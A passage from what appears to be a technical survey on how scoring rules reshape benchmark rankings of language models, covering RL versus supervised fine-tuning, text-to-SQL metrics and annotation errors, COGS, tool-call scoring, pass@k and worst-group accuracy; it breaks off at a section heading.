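| Qwen2.5-7B, Sokoban | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Sokoban | 0.92 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GeneralPoints | 0.71 | 0 | 0.68 |
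| Qwen2.5-7B, GeneralPoints | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

In the first three rows, the models were still solving the puzzles almost as well as before but giving the solutions in the old form. The scoring rule also determines which training method scores higher. On Sokoban with Qwen, RL scores 0.69 and SFT scores 0 under the new rule, while SFT scores 0.93 and RL scores 0 under the old one. A user would want the new rule, since the prompt asked for numbers. But a score of zero under that rule means that the model ignored an instruction, and isn't by itself evidence that the model learned nothing transferable about pushing boxes.

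The fourth row doesn't fit, because Qwen failed most GeneralPoints hands under either rule. Sticking to the old card values therefore can't be the main reason for its failures. This may partly reflect how Lin and colleagues picked their checkpoints. They reported the one with the best average over all the tests except the fake one, which favors checkpoints that had not yet become fixed on the training rule.

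To fix this, they varied the prompt during training. Each Sokoban example assigned four random words to the moves, so the model had to read the instructions to know what to write. Qwen's score with numbered moves rose from 0 to 0.89, above the 0.69 for RL, and its score under the old rule fell to 0. Adding written-out reasoning to the training examples raised the score with numbered moves to 0.98.

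Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles. On a larger Sokoban grid with two boxes, where the moves kept their usual names, Qwen scored 0.19 with ordinary supervised training and 0.09 with varied prompts. On GeneralPoints hands with unfamiliar large numbers, it scored 0.02 with ordinary training and 0.03 with varied prompts. Training on written-out reasoning raised the large-number score to 0.80, compared with 0.69 for RL. Answering in the old form therefore explains most of the failures when only the instructions change, but few or none of the failures on harder problems.

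Lin and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can match RL if the training data are good enough. That conclusion is reasonable for their two tasks, but the RL baseline was weak in places. On Sokoban, Llama reached only 0.43 in distribution after RL, compared with 0.92 after ordinary supervised training, so the RL-trained model's low scores on the changed prompts are weak evidence of how well RL generalises.

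### Explanations other than form

Other replies attribute the gap to the training itself. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL has an advantage in models that handle images and text, and tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues argue that some researchers stopped supervised training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but its scores on other tasks had risen little or fallen. After eight passes, those scores were higher than the original model's, reaching 63.3% on graduate-level science questions (up from 44.1%) and 68.9% on a test of following instructions (up from 64.2%).

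The early dip may still be related to form. Responses grew very long early in training, often while scores were at their lowest, then shortened as scores recovered. Ren and colleagues found that early responses kept exploring unproductive paths. This is a reasoning problem, but a rambling response is also less likely to end in an answer that a program can read.

In the most recent reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that RL usually trains on far more responses than SFT does. In their experiments, RL generated eight responses to every mathematics question, while SFT used one correct response. With that difference, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.8 on twelve non-mathematics tests after RL and 34.9 after SFT on responses from a larger model. When the researchers matched the number of responses and mixed responses from two sources, SFT reached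 44.4. That 0.6-point lead is about as large as the standard error of the difference, and each method had one training run, so a tie is the safer conclusion.

Much of the original gap comes from two tests on which the supervised model's scores are suspiciously low. It got 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, against 45.7% after RL, and 0.8% on a variant, MMLU-Pro+, against 31.8%. Guessing would give about 10% on MMLU-Pro, so 1.1% suggests that the scoring program found no usable answer in most of the responses, either because the model wrote its answer in another form or because it never reached an answer. The untuned model had a milder version of the problem, scoring 9.2% on MMLU-Pro.

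Leaving out those two tests shrinks the gap between RL and SFT from 8.8 points to 3.0, calculated from the published scores. Without using more data, one supervised mixture, with 70% of its responses from the RL-trained model and 30% from the larger one, comes within 0.3 points of RL on the other ten tests, though it trails by 3.6 on all twelve. Leaving out the two tests also moves a mixture with 90% of its responses from the larger model from fourth to second among the seven supervised models.

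This doesn't prove that answer form caused the low scores, and dropping the tests on which RL did best would narrow its lead in any case. Regrading the stored MMLU-Pro responses with a more tolerant extraction rule would show whether answer form was the cause. It would also test Hou and colleagues' explanation that more data helps because larger training sets include more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. Their main evidence is that, on MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, models trained on more data used those methods more often, both overall and in correct answers. But the number of correct answers that used rare methods would also have risen if the extra data had mainly taught the models to finish with an answer that could be extracted.

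## Do rankings change when queries, programs and logical forms are judged by what they do?

Spider tests how well systems turn English questions into database queries. Its rankings of 21 systems are almost the same whether queries are scored on matching the clauses of a reference query or on returning the same results (Kendall's tau = 0.91). Errors in the benchmarks change rankings much more. A bug in Spider's official scoring script lowers that tau to 0.40, and some systems moved nine places when researchers corrected the questions and reference queries in BIRD, a similar benchmark.

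### Different queries, same rows

Spider's development set has 1,034 questions about databases with 20 different layouts, each answered by a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. None of these databases appear in Spider's training data, so the test is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model fine-tuned on Spider. The tables and columns are new, but the style of the questions and reference queries is the same as in training.

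Suppose a question asks for the date of the most recent transcript. The reference query sorts the dates and takes the top one:

`SELECT transcript_date FROM Transcripts ORDER BY transcript_date DESC LIMIT 1`

A model asks for the maximum instead:

`SELECT MAX(transcript_date) FROM Transcripts`

Both queries return the same date from any table that contains at least one date. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, use this pair to show the problem with comparing the text of queries. Exact string match marks the model's query wrong. So does exact set match, Spider's official metric, which splits each query into clauses and compares them as sets. This method allows for clauses in a different order, but not for a different way of getting the same result.

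Execution accuracy runs the model's query and the reference query on a database and compares the results, so it accepts a correct query that is written differently from the reference. It can also accept a wrong one. If the reference selects people with `age >= 34` and the model writes `age > 34`, the results are identical on any database where nobody is exactly 34.

Test-suite accuracy runs the queries on many databases and accepts the model's query only if the results match on all of them. Two queries are truly equivalent if they give the same results on every possible database, which no program can decide in general. The metrics bracket that ideal:

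same string ⇒ equivalent ⇒ same results on the whole test suite ⇒ same results on one database in the suite

String match therefore gives a lower bound on the share of correct queries, and execution gives an upper bound. A well-chosen test suite lowers the upper bound.

To choose the databases, Zhong and colleagues made small changes to each reference query, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, changing a number or dropping a clause, which gave about 94 altered queries per reference. They then filled databases with random values, some close to the constants in the reference, and kept a database only if the reference returned a different result on it from an altered query that no earlier database had caught. On average, they kept 42 of 1,000 databases per question. Spider's original databases miss 5% of the altered queries, while the random ones miss less than 1%, most of which are equivalent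 to the reference. The researchers also checked 100 queries that the test suite accepted and exact set match rejected, and all of them were correct.

### How far the Spider ranking moves

The 21 systems are leaderboard submissions from 2020 or earlier, with accuracies from below 40% to above 70%. The table shows Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking and the test-suite ranking.

| Questions | Exact set match, bug fixed | Official script | Execution on one database |
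|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Hard | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Extra hard | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

The bug made the official script ignore the conditions that link one table to another, so a query that linked tables wrongly could still pass. This presumably matters more on harder questions, because more of them need several tables. Readers of the leaderboard would have thought the resulting ranking reflected differences between the models.

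With the bug fixed, exact set match rejects 2.6% of queries that the test suite accepts, but the rate reaches 8.1% for one system. The ranking changes because this rate varies between systems. One submission with 61% test-suite accuracy scored 8 points lower under exact set match and fell behind five systems with lower test-suite accuracy.

Execution on a single database has a larger average error, 6.5 points, but it overrates nearly all systems by a similar amount, so their order hardly changes. That makes it better for choosing a system than a metric that is wrong by 2.6 points on average but by 8 for one system.

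These figures leave out a common mistake, which is putting the wrong value in a query, such as the wrong city name. Spider's metric doesn't check values, so Zhong and colleagues put the reference values into each predicted query before running it. A system that often looks up the wrong city would not lose points under either metric.

The comparison also covers only systems built for Spider, which could learn how its annotators write queries. A prompted general-purpose model would be less likely to follow their habits, such as sorting and taking the top row instead of selecting the maximum. Exact set match would probably underrate such a model more than it underrates a fine-tuned system, as answer-level exact match (EM) did with InstructGPT. Running the queries and comparing their results removes this disadvantage.

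It still relies on some conventions. For the question "who is the oldest person?", a query that returns the name and the age fails, even though most users would be happy with it. A query that joins an unnecessary table gets full credit, even though it takes longer to run.

### When the reference query is wrong

Execution accuracy is reliable only if the reference query correctly answers the question, and often it doesn't. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found faults in 263 of 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. A language-model agent checked each question by running test queries, and SQL experts made the final decision. Spider 2.0's maintainers updated its reference queries in October 2025, after the audit.

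Some faults are plain errors. One reference passes latitude and longitude to a function in the wrong order, and another uses enrolment from kindergarten through grade 12 to answer a question about grades 1 through 12. Other faults are ambiguities. Of the 263 faulty BIRD questions, 78 have more than one reasonable reading or don't specify the output clearly. Seven of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions have an unstated requirement that the model strip quotation marks from the data.

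To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They then ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. Here are the systems whose ranks changed most, along with the two that tie for first after the corrections:

| System | Rank, original questions | Rank, corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
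| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tie) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tie) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.32. Each of the 100 questions is worth one percentage point, so some movement is expected. But the ranking on the same 100 uncorrected questions has a rho of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the small sample explains only a minor part of the change, though each model's exact rank is still uncertain.

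CHESS, which divides the task into several steps, rose from 62% to 81%, while SFT CodeS-15B, a supervised fine-tuned model, fell from 56% to 52%. On three questions, correcting only the reference query meant that CHESS's answer was marked right instead of wrong, and the fine-tuned model's was marked wrong instead of right. In at least two of these, the annotator had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting, and the fine-tuned model had made the same mistake.

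The model may have picked up that habit from BIRD's training queries. Two questions are too few to show this, but the concern applies to fine-tuned models in general. If the same annotators wrote the training and test sets, the test can reward a model for learning their errors and penalize a better system for avoiding them. Using new databases in the test set doesn't prevent this, because the annotators' habits carry over from one database to another.

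Corrections to the reference queries explain only part of the reordering. Jin and Zhu also rewrote 19 of the questions and 17 of the background hints, then had the systems answer again. Correcting only the SQL gave a ranking with a rho of 0.59 against the fully corrected one. The experts revised each item for up to three rounds to reach agreement with the reviewing agent, so the corrected version may lean toward a language model's reading of an ambiguous question.

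For six questions, they added rows to the database so that wrong queries would no longer return the right result by luck, which is the same idea as a test suite. The rankings with and without the added rows were similar, with a rho of 0.95. So on both Spider and BIRD, running each query on only one database lets some wrong queries pass but has little effect on the order of systems, while wrong references have a much larger effect.

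### Formulas that differ only in their numbering

Some outputs can't be checked by running them on a database. In COGS, the OOD test of new combinations of known words and structures, a model must write a logical formula that gives the meaning of a sentence. The metric is exact string match, which also scores details unrelated to meaning.

Variable numbering is the clearest case. COGS numbers each variable by the word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so the formula for "A cat rolled Lina" contains cat(x_1) and the formula for "Lina rolled a cat" contains cat(x_3). Replacing every x_3 with x_7 does not change the meaning, because the numbers are only labels, but the changed formula scores zero.

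*ReCOGS* introduces semantic exact match, a metric that compares meanings. A model's formula matches the reference if a one-to-one renaming of variables makes the two the same, ignoring the order of the parts joined by "AND". For example, "table(46) AND sturdy(46)" matches "table(1) AND sturdy(1)", but "table(46) AND sturdy(7)" doesn't, because it describes a table and some other thing that is sturdy.

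*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts) also changed the formulas themselves and retrained the models. Removing the meaningless prefix "x _" from every variable raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on proper names that it had seen only in isolation and now had to use as objects. Much of the failure on deeply nested sentences ("Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that...") came from length, because longer sentences need higher variable numbers, which the model had never produced. Joining some training examples to make longer ones, without adding deeper nesting, raised accuracy sharply.

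One part of COGS had seemed impossible for ordinary sequence models. Phrases such as "the cake on the table" occur only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. Both models in the study, a Transformer and an older kind of network called an LSTM, scored 0.0%. Adding training sentences with a different kind of modified subject, such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", raised the LSTM to 54.9% and the Transformer to 24.7%.

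This reverses their order on COGS as a whole, where the Transformer leads 81.3% to 32.1%. On the finished ReCOGS benchmark, the LSTM again leads on modified subjects, 13.4% to 4.5%. When two models both score zero, the metric can't rank them, and the overall average doesn't show which would do better on a test less strict about form.

These results don't isolate the effect of the metric, because the format, the training data and the scoring all changed together. Rescoring the original COGS outputs by semantic exact match would isolate it better, though it might not mark many more of them correct. On modified subjects, the original models kept attaching the modifier to word positions seen in training, which may reflect a wrong interpretation of the sentence and not only a wrong label. Neither model was pretrained, but the pretrained models T5 and BART also scored zero on modified subjects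 under exact string match.

Simplifying the formulas can also make a test too easy. Another team had removed the variables from COGS, and models scored much higher. But without variables, the formula for "A zebra needs to walk" doesn't show whether the zebra that needs something is the zebra that walks. Wu, Manning and Potts argue that the high scores were therefore partly illusory. ReCOGS keeps the variables but gives them random numbers. Parts of ReCOGS are harder than COGS as a result, because models can't use word position as a clue.

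### Tool calls scored in parts

Scoring the parts of an output is an intermediate option between matching the whole string and running it. *API-BLEND* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) does this for API calls, the commands a model writes to operate other software. A call has a name, which identifies an action such as booking a flight, and parameters, such as the destination and date.

They fine-tuned five models on a mixture of about 159,000 examples from five datasets and tested them on other collections of tools. API-F1 measures how well the call names match the reference, and Parameter-F1 does the same for the parameters. LCS-F1 uses the longest sequence of calls shared by the output and the reference, so it also depends on order. The table shows two levels of API Bank, one of the OOD benchmarks.

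| Model | Level 1, API-F1 | Level 1, Parameter-F1 | Level 2, API-F1 | Level 2, Parameter-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| MPT-30B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| StarCoder-15B | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

On level 2, FLAN-T5-XXL is the best of the five models at choosing the call and the worst at filling it in. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.4, so seven of the ten model pairs change order. Level 2 has only 71 examples, but FLAN-T5-XXL also drops from second place to last on level 1, which has 386.

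A developer could not have foreseen this from the in-distribution scores. On the test splits of the five training datasets, FLAN-T5-XXL ties with MPT-30B for first place on both metrics, with averages of 0.97 for the calls and 0.85 for the parameters. LCS-F1 wouldn't have helped either, because it ranks the models on level 2 exactly as API-F1 does. The rankings probably match because the average example has only 1.3 calls, so models have few chances to put calls in the wrong order.

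Averaging over many test sets again hides the disagreement. On average across all the OOD sets, MPT-30B, Falcon-40B, StarCoder-15B and LLaMA-2-7B rank in that order by both API-F1 and Parameter-F1. FLAN-T5-XXL has no comparable average because one benchmark's inputs were too long for it.

Basu and colleagues compared the calls as text and did not run them, so a low Parameter-F1 does not necessarily mean that the calls would fail. One of their examples has "NYC" where the reference has "NYC, New York", and another has the parameter "destination" where the reference has "destination_airport". Parameter-F1 counts both as errors, but a travel service might well accept either form of the city, while it would probably reject a parameter name it doesn't recognise. Running the calls would show which errors stop them from working.

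### Scattered errors and clustered errors

All-or-nothing scoring becomes harsher as outputs get longer, since one wrong token fails the whole output. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain why some abilities seem to be missing in smaller models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. They argue that, when the outputs are held fixed, the jump comes from the researcher's choice of metric.

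The arithmetic is simple if errors are independent. When each token is right with probability p, an output of L tokens is exact with probability

EM = p^L

For a 50-token query, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.95 to 0.99 raises exact match (EM) from about 8% to 61%, so a small, steady improvement in the model looks like a breakthrough when measured by EM.

This changes the gaps between models but not their order. If every model's errors were independent and all outputs had the same length, the model with the higher p would always have the higher EM. The ranking can reverse only if errors are distributed differently in different models.

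Suppose model A gets 5% of tokens wrong, independently, on outputs of 10 tokens. Its exact match (EM) is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. Model B gets 8% of tokens wrong, but all of its errors fall within a fifth of its outputs, so its EM is 80%. Model A is 3 points higher on token accuracy but 20 points lower on EM.

The general relation is

1 − EM = L × e / c

where e is the share of wrong tokens and c is the average number of wrong tokens in an output that has any. Model A has c = 1.25 and model B has c = 4. It is the same algebra as the earlier identity for EM and F1: the metrics part ways when models differ in how bad their failures are. Since c has to lie between 1 and L, an error rate of 5% on 10-token outputs is compatible with any EM from 50% to 95%. Token accuracy alone therefore says little about how often a long output is completely right.

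Which model is better depends on the use. Four in five of Model B's queries would work, but the rest would be badly wrong, perhaps because the model misinterpreted the question. Most of Model A's failed queries would need only one correction, but someone would have to find the error.

Several objections to Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation also apply to using partial credit in place of exact match. Much of the debate concerns token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to correct an answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance was only weakly related to exact match and didn't separate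 easy questions from hard ones.

The choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden improvement. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) checked three text-generation tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the improvement was still sudden under all of them.

Users care whether SQL and programs produce the right result, which neither token accuracy nor EM measures. Renaming a variable throughout a program changes many tokens without affecting the result, while replacing `>=` with `>` changes one token but can make a query return the wrong rows.

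### Letting the model try many times

The scores so far are based on one attempt per question. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers developed it for programs, where "solved" means that the program passes a set of tests, and later applied it to mathematics, where "solved" usually means that the final answer is right.

Making exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number of samples, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

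pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

The formula with combinations is unbiased because every group of k samples is itself a fair set of k attempts, and the formula averages over all of them. A simpler method uses the observed success rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this method gives estimates that are too low on average.

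The value of k can decide whether reinforcement learning appears to help. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pretrained models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. The models with reinforcement learning scored higher at k = 1, but the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds.

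In one experiment, they used the GRPO algorithm to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, which they treat as the OOD test.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
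| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the four models rank in opposite orders in the two columns (tau = −1). More training makes the model more likely to solve a problem in one try but less likely to solve it within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones.

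The OOD evidence from this experiment is weaker. On MATH500, the model after 150 steps is ahead at both values of k. Yue and colleagues also tried five other algorithms, and all six trained models beat the original at k = 256 by 0.2 to 1.2 points, or one to six problems out of 500. The later GRPO checkpoints fall behind by similarly small amounts. MATH500 is too easy at 256 attempts to tell these models apart. It is also not very different from the training data, because it is a set of competition problems in the same format.

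The ranking of the six algorithms also changes with k. DAPO has the highest pass@1 on MATH500 and the lowest pass@256, but all six are within 2.1 points of each other at k = 1 and within 1.0 point at k = 256, so choosing an algorithm based on either score would be risky.

Answer form probably affects the low-k scores more than the high-k ones. The pretrained models got no worked examples in their prompts, and Yue and colleagues note that they often wrote unformatted or nonsensical responses. Each of these counts as a failure at k = 1, but at k = 256 a model needs only one well-formed correct answer to get credit for a problem. Some of the 40-point gain in pass@1 on MATH500 may therefore come from better answer form, like the extra boxed answers in the multilingual model, and that part of the gain would not show up at a large k.

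### Requiring the reasoning to be right

A large k also gives a model many chances to guess correctly. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would answer about 64% of the problems correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts at each. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a pass@1024 score on AIME still doesn't prove that a model can solve the problems.

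Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), which counts an attempt as a success only if its written reasoning and its final answer are both correct. The formula is the same as for Pass@K, except that c is the number of attempts that pass both checks.

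Under ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B again caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the original model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH500 and the AMC23 competition set, since the original model soon found correct solutions to most of the problems.

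Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning from a reward based only on the final answer. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and faulty reasoning does so with probability β. If α is greater than β, responses with correct reasoning earn above-average rewards, so GRPO makes them more likely. This argument applies to the training problems and doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new ones. It also fails if a model has a faulty method that happens to give right answers.

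The results depend heavily on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that checked the reasoning. At k = 1,024, a single mistaken approval can turn a failure into a success. The researchers ran several checks on each response and reported results under three rules, which required approval from at least one check, most checks or all checks. They also read some of the hardest cases themselves and found that the original model often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

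Yue and colleagues had also read responses but reached a different conclusion. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems that it solved, the original model had at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge, while the trained model had one for four of six. These numbers are tiny, and the two studies examined different models, so the disagreement is unresolved. The guessing objection is weaker for programming, where a program has to pass all its tests, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossover there.

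The most informative test of OOD accuracy is Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues found that DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, showed no improvement on Minerva, even when they required correct reasoning. They attribute this to the mismatch with the training data. In Yue and colleagues' study, a different 32-billion-parameter model, trained on school and competition mathematics, scored about 9 points lower than its original version on Minerva at k = 128. The evidence that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve therefore comes mainly from AIME, whose problems and answers are much more like the training data.

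## Do accuracy, macro-F1 and worst-group accuracy agree on shifted classification tasks?

Accuracy, macro-F1 and worst-group accuracy usually agree when one model does better on every label and every group of texts. When models have different weaknesses, the metrics can rank them in nearly opposite orders. In one comparison of six ways to train a detector of toxic comments, the three methods with the highest accuracy had the three lowest worst-group accuracies. The method for combining scores from several tasks can also change the rankings, but on the main benchmarks it mostly reorders models that were already close.

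### Three scores from the same labels

Accuracy is the share of items that a model labels correctly. Let πₖ be the share of test items that belong to class k, and recallₖ the share of those items that the model gets right. Then

accuracy = Σₖ πₖ × recallₖ

so the label balance of the test set determines how much each class counts. Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight. It uses the formula for token F1 but counts items instead of words:

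F1ₖ = 2 × (items correctly put in class k) / (items that belong in class k + items put in class k)

macro-F1 = the plain mean of F1ₖ over all classes

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy a model gets on any group of test items. The groups can be the classes or combinations of the label with some other trait of the text. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests on shifted data, uses 16 groups for its toxicity task, combining each of eight demographic identities with each of the two labels.

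Suppose two models classify comments as toxic or harmless. Model A catches 20% of the toxic comments and correctly labels 99% of the harmless ones. For Model B, these rates are 80% and 90%. Each model's rates stay the same in both tests below, and only the share of toxic comments changes.

| Test set | Model | Toxic, caught | Toxic, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, cleared | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
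|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 toxic, 500 harmless | A | 100 | 400 | 5 | 495 | 59.5 | 52.0 |
| 500 toxic, 500 harmless | B | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 100 toxic, 900 harmless | A | 20 | 80 | 9 | 891 | 91.1 | 63.1 |
| 100 toxic, 900 harmless | B | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 89.0 | 76.5 |

B has higher accuracy and macro-F1 than A when the classes are balanced. When 10% of the comments are toxic, A has higher accuracy, but B still has higher macro-F1. A has higher accuracy whenever fewer than about 13% of the comments are toxic.

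Macro-F1 also depends on label balance, because F1 uses the number of items a model assigns to each class, and that number changes with the balance. If only 1% of the comments were toxic, A would lead on macro-F1 as well, by 59 to 54. Balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of the recalls, would stay at 59.5 for A and 85.0 for B at any balance. Worst-group accuracy with the two classes as groups would stay at 20 for A and 80 for B.

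Accuracy is the right choice if both kinds of error are equally bad and the test set has the same class balance as the data the model will be used on. A is more accurate in the second test, with 89 errors to B's 110, but a moderator who wants toxic comments removed would choose B.

On ordinary tests, accuracy and F1 give similar but not identical rankings. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) reports a Spearman correlation between the two of 0.77 for nine toxicity classifiers and 0.83 for eight sentiment classifiers. The toxicity figure is less certain because it relies on the majority vote of the nine models in place of the true labels, which weren't available.

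### A test where 50% can mean 100% and 0%

HANS is an out-of-distribution test for models fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that these models used the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. The shortcut mostly works on MNLI, whose training set has 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it.

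HANS contains 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates, and assuming that word overlap means entailment gives the right answer for exactly half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall, with 100% on the pairs where entailment holds and 0% on the rest.

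The table compares that strategy and coin flipping with four models trained on MNLI. The models' HANS figures are calculated from the published accuracies for each label and type of shortcut.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS, entailed half | HANS, other half | HANS accuracy | HANS macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | | 100 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| Coin flip | | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
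| DA | 72 | 99 | 2 | 50 | 35 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 50 | 35 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 6 | 51 | 39 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 12 | 55 | 45 |

The first two rows differ on macro-F1 but are indistinguishable on accuracy. BERT scores about five points above coin flipping on accuracy but about five points below it on macro-F1. It gets nearly everything right where the shortcut works and nearly everything wrong where it doesn't, so its overall accuracy of 55% could be mistaken for weak ability on a hard test.

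Human errors look quite different. Crowdworkers scored 75% on the entailed half and 77% on the other, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

Worst-group accuracy exposes the shortcut most clearly, but it can't rank these four models. With templates as groups, they all tie because each has at least one template on which its accuracy rounds to 0%. The metric also hides BERT's partial successes, such as its 39% accuracy on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists".

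Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 100% on both halves of HANS and left its MNLI accuracy almost unchanged. BERT could therefore learn the distinction, although HANS was no longer out-of-distribution for that model. HANS scores can also vary a lot between training runs of the same model, so a single run is weak evidence for a ranking.

### When better accuracy means a worse worst group

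The toxicity comparison comes from *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022), which trained BERT on the CivilComments dataset with six methods. It divides the comments into four groups by whether they are toxic and whether they mention a demographic identity.

| Training method | Accuracy, all comments | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| RCSV-U | 92.7 | 62.9 |
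| Correlation | 91.6 | 61.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.1 | 56.3 |
| RCSV | 90.2 | 70.6 |
| GroupDRO | 88.8 | 65.1 |
| IRM | 88.1 | 67.8 |

Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.33, so ten of the 15 pairs of methods change order. For every method, the worst group is toxic comments that mention an identity. RCSV, GroupDRO and IRM use the group labels during training, and all three give up some overall accuracy for a better result on that group. The trade looks good for RCSV, which loses 0.9 points overall and gains 14.3 in the worst group compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

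The rankings of the same six methods agree better on MultiNLI (MNLI), where tau is 0.6. The worst group is neutral sentence pairs that contain a negation, which models tend to mistake for contradictions. Five of the methods are within half a point of each other on overall accuracy but spread over four points on worst-group accuracy, so overall accuracy would give little reason to choose among them.

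Models with higher worst-group accuracy can have lower worst-class precision, where precision is the share of items put in a class that belong there. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind GLUE-X, found this on several of the 12 image, text and medical-record datasets on which they trained more than 10,000 models. The earlier example shows how this can happen. B is far more accurate than A on its worst class, but it is also much more likely to flag a harmless comment. When 10% of the comments are toxic, 47% of the comments that B flags are toxic, compared with 69% for A.

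The metric can also affect a ranking before the final test, because developers use a metric on validation data to decide when to stop training. In *Change is Hard*, stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy on CivilComments an average of 13.7 points below the best reached during training. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy reduced that gap to 3.2 points and required no group labels. A method can therefore rank lower on worst-group accuracy because of the stopping rule its developers chose.

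Worst-group scores from different studies are hard to compare even on the same dataset. BERT with ordinary fine-tuning has a worst-group accuracy of 56.3 on CivilComments with four groups and 63.2 in *Change is Hard*, which divides the comments by eight identities.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models on BOSS

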